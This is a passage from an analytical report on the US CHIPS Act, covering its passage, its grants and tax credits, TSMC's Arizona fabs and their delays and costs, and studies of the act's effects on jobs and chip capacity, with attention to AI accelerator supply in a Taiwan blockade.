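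As the bill's main sponsor, Cornyn knew its history well, but he was also trying to hurry the House along. He was comparing Congress before and after the pandemic, not before and after the chip shortage. The 96–4 vote came when Americans were short of masks, months before car makers ran short of chips. His account is good evidence that a general scare about supply chains helped the authorization pass, but weaker evidence that the chip shortage in particular did.

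The shortage more plausibly explains the appropriation than the authorization. Congress can leave an authorized program unfunded for years, but in 2021 car companies, governors and representatives from car-making districts began asking it to fund this one. That October, the Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip shortage* reported that the shortage was pushing Congress to act because car buyers could see its effects, although many members regarded China as the real threat.

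Even so, the shortage did not produce a larger majority in the Senate. The number of senators voting no rose from four in 2020 to 32 in 2021 and 33 in 2022. Cotton, Hawley, James Risch and Marco Rubio had each sponsored one of the 2020 chip bills, and all four voted against the final law. The later bills cost far more and included a great deal besides chips, so the votes are an imperfect test of the shortage's effect. But they show that senators found it much easier to approve of chip factories in principle than to agree on a bill to pay for them. The Senate took 14 months to get from its first vote for the money to its last, and cars were scarce for much of that time.

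Senators cited both the chip shortage and competition with China in the final debate, which the Congressional Record prints as *CHIPS Act of 2022*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, began with Beijing's spending on new technology, then described a General Motors plant in his state that had stopped twice that year for lack of chips. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the shortage had cost the American economy $240 billion in 2021. Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, said that no competition mattered more than the one with China over technology. Bernie Sanders attacked the bill as a $76 billion "blank check" for profitable companies, but agreed that there was a shortage and that the United States should make more chips. He objected to the terms and wanted the government to receive a share of the profits.

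The way lawmakers divided the money is better evidence of their motives than their speeches are. They reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion, about 5%, for older chips. They would probably have put most of the money there if they had mainly wanted to prevent another car shortage. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had assigned about 59% of its awards to leading-edge processors, about 20% to leading-edge memory and only 10% to current and older types, according to the Congressional Research Service.

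The shortage probably helped get the program funded, perhaps years sooner. Rivalry with China and dependence on Taiwan influenced what the program bought more than the shortage did. This matters for AI because a law designed around the chips that ran out in 2021 would have paid for fabs that cannot make accelerators.

### "Too late for the shortage"

Opponents objected that a new fab takes three to five years to start production, so the shortage would be over before the first subsidized chip appeared. *“CHIPS” Feeds Spending Spree*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, added that companies had already committed nearly $200 billion to new production without the subsidies. It also describes the June 2020 bill as a response to the shortage, but the sponsors' announcement does not support this. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told The Washington Times (2021) that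 the shortage would end in the second half of 2022. When the law passed, Axios (2022) reported that the first subsidized chips would probably not arrive before 2025.

Supporters mostly conceded that the subsidies would not relieve the shortage quickly. At a May 2021 event reported by the Lincoln Daily News, Warner said that the money was "not going to solve this overnight" and would take the Commerce Department years to invest. The car makers wrote in their letter that new foundries take years to build. They suggested a tax credit that would also cover new production lines in existing plants, which would bring relief sooner. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Marketplace (2021) that chips were scarce at that moment, but that the CHIPS Act was meant to raise American production over the long term.

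They answered that there would be another crisis. At a March 2022 hearing, Cantwell called the shortages "just a sample of what is to come" if Congress did nothing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell at Semiconductor Hearing*. She pointed to Taiwan's dominance in the most advanced chips and said that relying on foreign suppliers without an American alternative was a security risk.

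Supporters sometimes treated the two problems as one. On the day of the final Senate vote, Schumer said the bill would "help end the chips crisis" and eventually make cars and washing machines cheaper. In May 2022, while still pressing for the money, Raimondo warned in IndustryWeek's *Global Chip Shortage Likely to Last Through 2023* (2022) that the shortage would last through at least 2023. Even on her forecast, a fab started that summer would have opened too late to relieve the shortage.

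The objection was a correct criticism of the CHIPS Act as relief for car makers. Cantwell's answer holds only if the next disruption comes after the new fabs open and involves chips they can make. A fab making the newest processors would have done little for car plants in 2021.

After a blockade, the same delay would create a risk that voters and legislators lose interest once they can buy what they want again, while the fabs are still under construction and need support. In 2022 Congress avoided part of this problem by committing five years of funding in advance.

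### What the program's officials thought it could do

Dan Kim, who became chief economist of the office that ran the program, spoke frankly about the program's limits in the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. He remembers parking lots near Detroit full of unfinished cars, and cruise ships worth a billion dollars waiting for $2,000 worth of chips. When he worked for a chip company, officials asked how soon it could open another fab.

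When Kim joined the program, people from the national security and intelligence agencies asked him whether the money could end U.S. dependence on China and Taiwan. "With $39 billion, no," he told them. It might be possible with $3 trillion, but he doubted that it would be worth doing. The chip industry was investing about $150 billion a year, so $39 billion over five years was roughly 5% of what companies were spending anyway.

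More than a year before the law passed, Raimondo said in Axios' *Commerce secretary on U.S. chip crisis* (2021) that "$52 billion is not nearly enough" and that private investors would have to put in twice as much again.

Kim's office aimed for resilience instead of self-sufficiency. Its published goals included at least two clusters of leading-edge processor fabs in the United States, along with advanced packaging and some older chips. It set no target for the share of American demand that domestic fabs should meet. Kim says a target would have suggested that the country meant to supply itself. Companies were unwilling to build that much capacity at once, Kim adds, and doing so "would have crashed the market".

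He would prefer to measure resilience by how long it takes to recover from a disruption. A chip designed for one fab cannot simply move to another. The new fab needs the right process and trained staff, and has to show that it can make that chip reliably, which Kim says takes two or three years for something like a graphics processor. A country without a fab has to build one first, so a country with even one small, working leading-edge fab can recover much faster.

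That is a sensible goal for an insurance program, but the program could meet it without adding much to world output. A few fabs in Arizona and Texas would preserve the necessary skills whether they added to fabs in Asia or replaced them. Kim also worried about overcapacity. The chip industry swings between shortage and glut, and he expected subsidies approved during a shortage to pay for fabs during the next glut. The AI boom has since caused shortages of some chips instead, and in the interview he predicted that memory would be scarce in 2026, but nobody designed the CHIPS Act expecting this.

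### How a blockade would compare

The CHIPS Act was partly a response to the risk of a blockade, which Congress was already considering when it debated the bill. In his February 2022 speech, Cornyn recalled President Carter's 1980 warning that the United States would treat an attempt to control the Persian Gulf, and with it the oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz, as an attack on its vital interests. Cornyn said the same could apply to a blockade that cut off chips from Asia.

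In several ways a blockade would be a stronger trigger than the shortage of 2021:

- **Size.** The shortage left fabs everywhere running flat out. A blockade would remove most of the world's leading-edge production within weeks, and also Taiwan's older chips, so car makers would suffer along with AI companies.
- **Cause.** Critics could say in 2021 that the market would correct itself, and they had a point. It would be harder to say this about a government that had cut off supplies on purpose and could do so again.
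- **Type of chip.** The shortage created demand for old chips while the law paid mostly for new ones. After a blockade, the chips that had run out and the chips that governments wanted to subsidize would largely be the same.

The last point has a political drawback. Car plants employ thousands of people in many congressional districts, and when they shut down, governors and representatives who might otherwise have ignored chip policy got involved. Few workers lose their jobs when a data center cannot get accelerators. AI companies have money and access to politicians, but the public might not feel much sympathy for them. Congress would probably care more about the effects on phones, computers and cars than about the effect on AI.

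A blockade could also leave less money for fabs. The $2 trillion loss that Rhodium Group estimated would mean a deep recession in many countries, with lower tax revenue and more people needing help. Sanders complained in 2022 that Congress found money for chipmakers but not for child care or housing, and that would persuade more people if unemployment were rising. Governments would also want more ships, missiles and ammunition. But the CHIPS program first became law as part of a defense bill, and legislators who saw fabs as military necessities might pay for them out of a growing defense budget. Peacock and Wiseman's history of British spending suggests that voters accept higher taxes in a war, but it is less clear that they would in a blockade without fighting.

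It is also uncertain how quickly the government could set up a second program. About 19 months passed between January 2021, when the shortage was already clear, and the signing of the CHIPS Act, and the Commerce Department did not announce its first final award until September 2024. Officials now have experience running such a program, which should make a second one quicker. But Congress would have to vote again, because as the law stood in July 2026, the program's last year of funding was fiscal 2026 and the tax credit was only for projects that began construction before December 31, 2026.

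Even with the money, it might be hard to find someone to build the fabs. In 2021, Axios reported, many people thought the fastest way to make more leading-edge chips in America was to persuade TSMC and Samsung to do it. That was possible because TSMC was making large profits and could send its engineers abroad. But during a blockade, most of its staff and factories would be cut off in Taiwan.

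## Project records: what had been built in the United States by the end of 2026

By December 2026, TSMC's first fab in Arizona had been making chips for about two years, including processors for some of Nvidia's AI accelerators. TSMC had also finished the building for a second fab, was constructing a third and was promising about ten in all. It could not yet package accelerators in Arizona, so AI processors made there still had to go abroad before they could be used. The accelerators' memory came from Asia.

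### Where the grants went

By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four companies got 84% of the combined total: TSMC (up to $11.6 billion), Intel ($7.9 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). All four make leading-edge processors or memory, so nearly four-fifths of the awards went to those kinds of chips.

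The department pays out each award by reimbursing the company as it reaches agreed milestones, and the last project should be complete in October 2033. Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements for 18 projects but, as far as public records showed in June 2026, were still waiting for final awards. Those agreements were worth about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed, which makes power chips. The wait may hurt these companies but hardly affects AI, because none of them makes advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory.

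The CHIPS Act grant program continued after President Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate, a standard that almost none of the 40 projects met. Yet by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly canceled or reduced. TSMC's and Micron's grants fell below 4% of project value because the companies promised to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million. Samsung had announced no such increase, and its grant was still worth 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment.

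Judging grants by their share of promised investment encourages companies to make large promises. A bigger promise costs TSMC little until it builds. Its grant of up to $6.6 billion was about 10% of the $65 billion it had promised by 2024, and the same grant is 2.5% of the $265 billion it promises now.

Intel's award changed the most. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of Intel's funding into a 9.9% stake in the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the award for commercial fabs and $3.2 billion from a separate program for military chips. In return, the government dropped the construction milestones in Intel's original contract, so Intel could keep the $5.7 billion even if it built its fabs late or not at all.

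Intel's agreement with the US government gives the company a reason to stay in chipmaking. If Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage a sale. This helps keep an American maker of advanced chips in business, but it doesn't commit Intel to any particular fab.

Some of the program's money may also go to things other than fabs. In January 2026 the Commerce Department proposed giving USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in exchange for shares.

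### A tax credit with a deadline

For the biggest builders, the investment tax credit is now worth far more than the grants. At the 35% rate that Congress set in 2025, $100 billion of qualifying investment would earn a $35 billion credit, more than all the grants the program had awarded by January 2025. That credit would also exceed the $24 billion that Rinehart and Kirchhoff gave as its value for the whole industry.

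Only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026 qualify for the investment tax credit, and the last year of grant funding ended on September 30. As of July 2026, Congress had not extended either, and the Congressional Research Service described an extension as something lawmakers might consider.

Companies can meet the credit's deadline by starting construction, whenever they finish. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the credit was due to close to new projects. It attributed the expansion to customer demand, but a company that expected to build the fab eventually would have had a good reason to start before the new year. A burst of groundbreakings in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that chip supply will grow much soon.

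### TSMC's promises in Arizona

TSMC promised $12 billion for one fab in 2020. In December 2022, it added a second fab and raised the total to about $40 billion (TSMC 2022). By April 2024, the plan was for three fabs and $65 billion. In March 2025, the company promised another $100 billion, for a total of six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center.

The latest increase came in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) put the new total at $265 billion and credited the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, instead cited demand from American customers. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs, two packaging plants and the research center. On its own website, TSMC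 says only that it intends to build "several more" fabs and more packaging plants.

In December, TSMC put its total planned US investment at $265 billion, while the White House put it at $365 billion. At the groundbreaking, Wei spoke of investing another $100 billion, and Trump told the audience that this brought the total to $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported the money as new. Hours later, a TSMC spokesperson told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026). The White House stood by its figure, but TSMC's is better because the company would have to spend the money.

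### What is running and what is planned

Most of that $265 billion is for fabs that do not exist yet. The construction dates in the table come from TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The processes for the later fabs come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the generations after 2-nanometer.

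| Arizona fab | Process | State in the second half of 2026 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished, equipment due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction, equipment due in September 2027 | Late 2028 or 2029 (estimate) |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Preparing the site | Around 2030 (estimate) |
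| Fifth | A14 | Ground broken on December 4 | No date |
| Sixth | A14 | Planned | No date |
| Four more | 2 nm or newer | Announced in July | No date |

The estimates assume that the later fabs go up about as fast as the earlier ones. The first fab received its first equipment in December 2022 and reached volume production about two years later, while the second should need less than one year. If the third takes a length of time between those two, it will start production between mid-2028 and late 2029. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC cannot legally make 2-nanometer chips in the United States until it is making A14 chips in Taiwan, which it expects to do by late 2028.

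The fabs in Arizona will stay at least a generation behind those in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC promised to bring the most advanced process then in production to Arizona. By the time the first fab opened, fabs in Taiwan had been making 3-nanometer chips for about two years.

The first fab's yield, the share of chips that work, now matches that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said it was about four percentage points higher. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons to discount the 2024 figure. TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan. And most of the first Arizona chips were small ones for Apple and AMD, around 100 square millimeters, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800. A speck of dust spoils one chip whatever its size, so a wafer of large chips loses a bigger share of its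 output.

### Why projects ran late

| Project | First planned start | Later plan | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install equipment |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding, then AI demand |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding, according to industry media |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
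| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of workers and supplies, according to the county |

These dates come from the Congressional Research Service. TSMC's first fab opened in late 2024, ahead of its revised date and about four and a half years after the company announced it. The second should take about as long, from its announcement in December 2022 to its opening in the second half of 2027. So far, TSMC's experience with the first fab has not made the time from announcement to opening much shorter.

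The subsidy program caused some of the delay. Samsung and TSMC had announced opening dates before they knew how much money they would get. The Commerce Department signed its first preliminary agreement in December 2023, 16 months after the law passed. That month Samsung postponed its Texas fab, and in January 2024 TSMC said uncertainty over its award was one reason for postponing its second Arizona fab. A government that wanted fabs quickly after a blockade would do better to offer a credit that companies can count on in advance than to make them compete for grants.

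Skilled labor was the problem at TSMC's first fab. The company wanted to bring in experienced workers from Taiwan, but Arizona's building unions objected, and they did not reach a settlement with TSMC until December 2023. Micron's New York site was subject to environmental rules because the company planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Congress had exempted some subsidized fabs from environmental review in 2024, but Micron's plan still had to be reviewed. Permits in the United States take about twice as long as in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues.

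Demand had the largest effect on companies' building plans. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio fab if it could not find more customers, though it was still building there in June 2026. TSMC, which had more orders than it could fill, moved its second fab forward from 2028 to 2027.

After a blockade, customers would be easy to find and officials would probably approve permits faster. But workers and supplies would be harder to get. Patel and colleagues report that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, that three of the five main construction companies in Arizona are Taiwanese, and that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up plants in Arizona by late 2025.

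This dependence could also stop the fab that is already running. In 2025 an outage at a gas plant run by the supplier Linde sent impure gas into the Phoenix fab, and TSMC had to scrap millions of dollars' worth of wafers. Patel and colleagues report that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. If a blockade cut off a chemical or spare part that comes only from Taiwan, the Phoenix fab could lose production at a time when the United States most needed its chips.

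### What an American fab costs

Estimates of the extra cost of a US fab range from about 30% to 400%, mostly because they measure different things. The 30% estimate that Rinehart and Kirchhoff cite covers building a fab and running it for ten years. The highest estimate comes from TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, who said in July 2026, according to TrendForce, that constructing a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan.

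Both can be true if Huang meant the building alone, because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. In the example from the economic theory above, a $20 billion fab consists of a $5 billion building and $15 billion of equipment. If that fab is in Arizona, and the same building would cost between $1 billion and $1.25 billion in Taiwan, the whole fab would cost about $16 billion there, which makes the American fab about 25% more expensive.

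A 35% tax credit on the American fab would be worth $7 billion if all the spending qualified, which is more than the $4 billion cost difference. But whether the credit covers the difference depends heavily on how much of the cost is construction. If the building costs $5 billion in Taiwan and $20 billion to $25 billion in Arizona, the American fab costs nearly twice as much in total, and the credit is too small to cover the difference.

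Running costs are higher too. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its overall gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. If overseas fabs brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, for example, a three-point fall would mean their own margin was 30 points lower than in Taiwan.

In 1996 TSMC decided to build an earlier American fab, WaferTech, in Washington State. The project took four years to settle down, and even then its profit margin was 20% to 25% lower than TSMC's margin on identical products in Taiwan. Morris Chang, the company's founder, drew on that experience when he called the new American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". He predicted that chips from American fabs would cost too much to compete in world markets.

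So far Chang has been right about the cost but too pessimistic about the result. The Phoenix fab makes a profit in a market where AI companies will pay a great deal for chips. Making a profit would be harder in a weaker market, particularly when the equipment needs replacing.

### What Arizona makes for AI

The Phoenix fab makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, as Faisal reports. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) lists Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as the fab's other customers. Blackwell is a 4-nanometer design. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process, which Arizona will not have until 2027.

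Apple uses much of the fab's output. Apple's Tim Cook said at the December ceremony that the fab would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). A standard wafer holds roughly 600 chips of 100 square millimeters, so 100 million of them would need about 170,000 wafers. That is more than eight months of full production at the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned in 2020.

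If the same fab made only AI processors, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about seven million Blackwell accelerators a year, before subtracting defective chips. A wafer has room for about 60 chips of 800 square millimeters, and each accelerator uses two. In a blockade, AI companies could try to outbid Apple for the wafers, or the government could give those companies priority.

In 2026, TSMC was preparing to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. One of its senior executives told Reuters that the company aims to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Amkor, an American packaging company that has agreed to work with TSMC, is building a plant in nearby Peoria, but it has changed the site and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Until one of these plants is working, AI processors made in Arizona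 have to go overseas for packaging, mostly to Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan before then would leave the Phoenix fabs with wafers that they could not turn into accelerators.

The United States still makes only a small share of the world's leading-edge processors. Patel and colleagues estimate that Taiwan had more than 90% of advanced capacity in late 2025, so the United States, South Korea and all other countries together had less than 10%. The American share of finished AI accelerators is close to zero because the packaging and memory come from abroad.

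Forecasts for 2030 should be read with caution. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the CHIPS program would put the United States on track to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge processors by the end of the decade. TrendForce reports that the City of Phoenix now expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips, but only once every announced fab is complete.

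Perhaps one or two of the eight Arizona fabs planned for those processes will be running by 2030. If the eight are equal in size and TSMC's other fabs are by then as large as assumed in the 30% figure, Arizona would have 5% to 10% of this newest capacity. Its share would be somewhat higher if TSMC's expansion in Taiwan is also unfinished. The 3- and 4-nanometer fabs would add to American output, but most of the best accelerators will probably have moved to newer processes.

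Intel also makes leading-edge chips in the United States. Even when these go into laptops, they can free capacity in Taiwan for AI chips. Intel reportedly plans to make 80% to 90% of the main processor tiles for its Nova Lake PC chips on its own 18A process instead of buying them from TSMC, which would free some of TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity for other customers. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper that expects AMD, which sells both server processors and AI accelerators, to be among the main beneficiaries. The added AI capacity would depend on Taiwan's chips still being able to reach their buyers.

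### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory is the other missing part. SK Hynix and Samsung make their high-bandwidth memory mainly in South Korea. Micron is an American company, but it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so a blockade would also threaten some of its supply. SK Hynix has an American award of up to $958 million, but its planned Indiana plant will package memory chips, not make them.

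Demand for memory chips exceeded supply in 2026. Unlike the shortage of 2021, this one directly limited the production of AI accelerators. Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027, as did an industry executive in a January forecast cited by the Congressional Research Service.

High prices gave chipmakers the money and the motive to expand. In March 2026, worldwide chip sales were 79% higher by value than a year earlier. SK Hynix's customers were reportedly offering to pay for new production lines. Micron began work on its New York site in January, but it had planned that fab long before the shortage. The federal government did much less than it had after 2021. By July, Congress had neither extended the CHIPS program nor set aside new money for memory.

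Little of the new American capacity will arrive while the memory shortage lasts. Micron plans to start production at its first new Idaho fab in 2027, but its New York fab will not open until the third quarter of 2030, more than two years after the shortage is forecast to end.

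## Statistical studies and the question of what would have been built anyway

The memory shortage of 2026 pushed companies to expand without any new subsidy program, so some of the fabs subsidized since 2022 would presumably have been built anyway. Records of awards and groundbreakings cannot show how many, because they cover only what happened. Economists have begun to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies, mostly for jobs, because employment figures are available within months, while plant-level data on investment and output take years.

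### The promise of subsidies and chip jobs

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in an outcome in places that a policy affected with the change in similar places that it did not. The gap between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, applied the method to county employment figures from 2015 to early 2025. They compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with 752 counties that had other high-tech industries but no chip facilities. Of those 149 counties, they also compared the 83 that had a fab with the 66 that did not.

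| Estimated gain | Chip counties against other high-tech counties | Fab counties against other chip counties |
|---|---|---|
| Chip jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Chip jobs nationwide | 16,390 | 14,940 |
| Jobs in related industries nationwide | about 31,000 | about 15,000 |

The national figures are the county figures multiplied by the number of affected counties. The total is 30,000 to 45,000 jobs in the final version of June 2026. It was 42,465 to 54,385 in a draft from the previous autumn, according to *Study shows positive impacts of the CHIPS Act (Brookings Institution)* (2025), from Columbia's Center for Political Economy.

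The gains began around June 2021, when the Senate passed its first funding bill, and had mostly ended by the time Biden signed the CHIPS Act 14 months later. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired because they expected subsidies. As evidence, they show that shares in American chipmakers beat the market on May 19, 2021, the day after Schumer filed the bill. GlobalFoundries announced a $1 billion expansion in New York that July, at an event with Schumer and Raimondo.

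The chip shortage could also explain the jump in employment. Erten and colleagues counter that chips were already scarce by late 2020, so a response to scarcity alone should have started about five months sooner. They add that Canada's small chip industry had no similar jump.

The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, whose comments appear with the published study, was not persuaded. The comparison counties never had more than 3,000 chip workers between them, so their chip employment could hardly change. Subtracting that near-zero change leaves almost the whole rise in the chip counties, whatever caused it. Chodorow-Reich also compared chipmaking with other high-tech industries and agreed that chip employment had grown unusually fast after May 2021. But once he removed the jumps that came from reclassifying factories, German employment in electronic components followed much the same path as American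 chip employment, which points to worldwide demand for chips as the cause.

He also suggested that the shortage and the subsidies may both have been necessary. The shortage meant that companies had to expand somewhere, and the promise of subsidies brought the expansion to the United States. In that case, the law would have brought jobs to American counties but added little to world capacity.

Pinelopi Goldberg, the other discussant, pointed out that national chip employment had lost almost all of its earlier gains by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel. John Haltiwanger, an economist in the audience, had seen preliminary data in which the rise came largely from fewer plants closing. If so, the prospect of subsidies may have kept older plants open, which helps carmakers more than AI companies.

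The study gives fair evidence that the prospect of federal money affected hiring. Erten reported that counties whose companies later won awards gained more jobs than chip counties whose companies did not, though the difference was smaller than in the main results. It is unclear how much of the increase the shortage would have caused without any bill in Congress.

### One county in Arizona

Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studies Maricopa County, where TSMC and Intel are building their Arizona fabs. No single county resembles Maricopa closely enough to serve as a comparison, so for each industry Wu and Liu combined 40 counties with similar employment in that industry, weighting them so that the combination followed Maricopa's trend before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They estimate the investment's effect from the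 gap that opened between Maricopa and the combined counties after that date.

They left out neighboring counties, which might share in the gains, and counties with chip investments of more than $10 billion. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each comparison county as if it had received the fabs, and checked how often a gap that large appeared.

Chip manufacturing employment averaged 2% below that of the synthetic county, which is not a measurable change. By 2025 it was 7% below, a gap of about 1,300 jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting its Arizona workforce as part of a company-wide restructuring.

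Construction did far better. Employment was 33% higher than in the synthetic county in nonresidential building and 13% higher among contractors who install wiring, plumbing and ventilation, for a combined gain of about 9,700 jobs. Suppliers added another 7,100 jobs, more than 80% of them in wholesale trade and technical services. Wu and Liu think specialized suppliers will not move their factories to Arizona until the fabs there buy enough to justify it. Until then, the suppliers' materials come from abroad and their local jobs are in sales and support.

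By 2025 the total gain had reached 26,500 jobs. Wu and Liu divide $14.5 billion in federal grants by that number and get about $550,000 per job. Adding their estimate of $11.2 billion in tax credits raises the cost to nearly $1 million per job. Estimates in earlier studies of government spending ranged from $22,000 to $125,000.

The $14.5 billion grant figure is probably somewhat too high, because it includes TSMC's and Intel's entire awards, and Intel's also covers projects in other states. A larger problem, which makes the cost per job look too low, is that the calculation credits the subsidies with every job the investment created. If half of the investment would have come to Arizona without federal money, the grants cost $1.1 million for each additional job. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the CHIPS Act, so at least some of the jobs would probably have been created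 without the subsidies.

### Jobs are a poor guide to wafers

Wu and Liu attribute much of the difference between their results and those of Erten and colleagues to the scale of investment. An average over 149 counties includes many with modest projects, while Maricopa has commitments of about $300 billion. This difference in scale explains why construction gained thousands of jobs there, compared with one or two hundred in a typical county. Intel's layoffs explain part of the difference in chip jobs.

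The results also depend on the comparison group. Erten and colleagues compared chip counties with places that had almost no chip workers, so their estimate includes any nationwide rise in chip hiring. Wu and Liu compared Maricopa with other counties that made chips. Those counties also gained chip jobs from 2021 to 2024 and then lost some, so this comparison removes the nationwide rise. Both results can be right, since chip counties as a group hired more and Maricopa hired no more than the rest of them.

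Neither study measures chip output. In Maricopa, chip employment fell behind that of the synthetic county in the same period that TSMC and Intel each started a leading-edge fab there. Anyone who inferred capacity from jobs would have concluded that the county was making fewer chips. The link between jobs and capacity is generally weak because chipmaking uses so much equipment. American chip companies invested about $100,000 per employee in 2022, six times the average for manufacturing.

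The studies also cover only the United States. If TSMC builds a fab in Phoenix and cancels a similar one in Tainan, Maricopa County's construction boom looks the same as it would if TSMC built both. At the discussion of the Brookings study, the economist John Sabelhaus asked whether the CHIPS Act had reduced chip employment overseas, and nobody had an answer.

There seems to be no comparable study of the act's effect on investment or output. Erten and colleagues added up the capital spending that 23 American chip companies reported. It rose in 2021 and 2022, then stayed roughly flat in the two years after the law passed. But these totals omit TSMC and Samsung and lack a comparison group. GAO's federal audit *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) lists 49 projects at 24 companies and reports progress on milestones. Completed milestones show that work took place,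 but not whether the award was needed.

### What subsidies do beyond the border

The best statistical evidence on effects abroad predates the CHIPS Act. Goldberg and colleagues, whose estimate of learning by doing appeared in the discussion of theory, used 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought wafers from foundries between 2004 and 2019. The responses give the price, chip type and the foundry's country. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without their own fabs, and the analysis leaves out memory chips.

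Prices alone do not reveal costs, because a foundry with few rivals can charge more. Goldberg and colleagues therefore estimated how buyers respond to price, worked out the profit margin that each country's foundries would choose, and subtracted it. They then related the remaining cost to wages, chip type and experience. As in Irwin and Klenow's model, unit cost is proportional to a power of experience, here H^γ, where

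H = 1 + own output of this chip type + α × own output of other types + μ × other countries' output of this type,

with all output added up over past years. They estimate γ at −0.36, α at 0.18 and μ at 0.14.

The value of μ means that a foundry learns about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one it makes itself. But the rest of the world makes far more wafers than any newcomer. Suppose a new American foundry has made 100,000 wafers of some type and foundries abroad have made a million. Its experience is then equivalent to making 240,000 wafers itself, with more than half of that experience coming from abroad, and its costs are about 27% lower than if it had learned only from its own production. That would help a fab built during a crisis to survive afterwards.

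The benefit to the leader is much smaller. In the same example, the American foundry's 100,000 wafers add only 1.4% to the experience of a Taiwanese foundry that has made a million, which lowers its costs by about 0.5%. American subsidies would therefore do little to make Taiwan's chips cheaper, at least through this channel.

These estimates depend heavily on the model. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that foundries learn only from their own output of the same chip type, the estimated cost reduction from each doubling of experience was 4.5%. Allowing learning across chip types raised the figure to 12.4%, and allowing learning across borders raised it to 22.3%. Four months earlier, the slides for a talk by Goldberg (2025), *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, put the last figure at 44%, with a margin of error from 21% to 60%. The evidence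 for cross-border learning is mainly that latecomers such as China started out charging less than Taiwan and Japan had. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that early subsidies could produce the same pattern.

They also used the model to look for undisclosed subsidies. After allowing for everything they could measure, they found that foundries outside Taiwan had costs between 4% (United States) and 7% (Japan) lower than Taiwan's. They interpret the gap as production subsidies. It could equally reflect anything else the model misses, and it is hard to reconcile with the poor margins of TSMC's first American fab, in Washington State.

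In Goldberg and colleagues' model, buyers switch readily between countries. A small supplier that cuts its price by 1% gains about 16% more orders for that type of chip, largely at the expense of other suppliers. They did not estimate how much total demand for chips would grow if all of them became cheaper. So their results show that subsidies can easily move production from one country to another, but not how much capacity subsidies add.

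### The grant, the tax credit and TSMC

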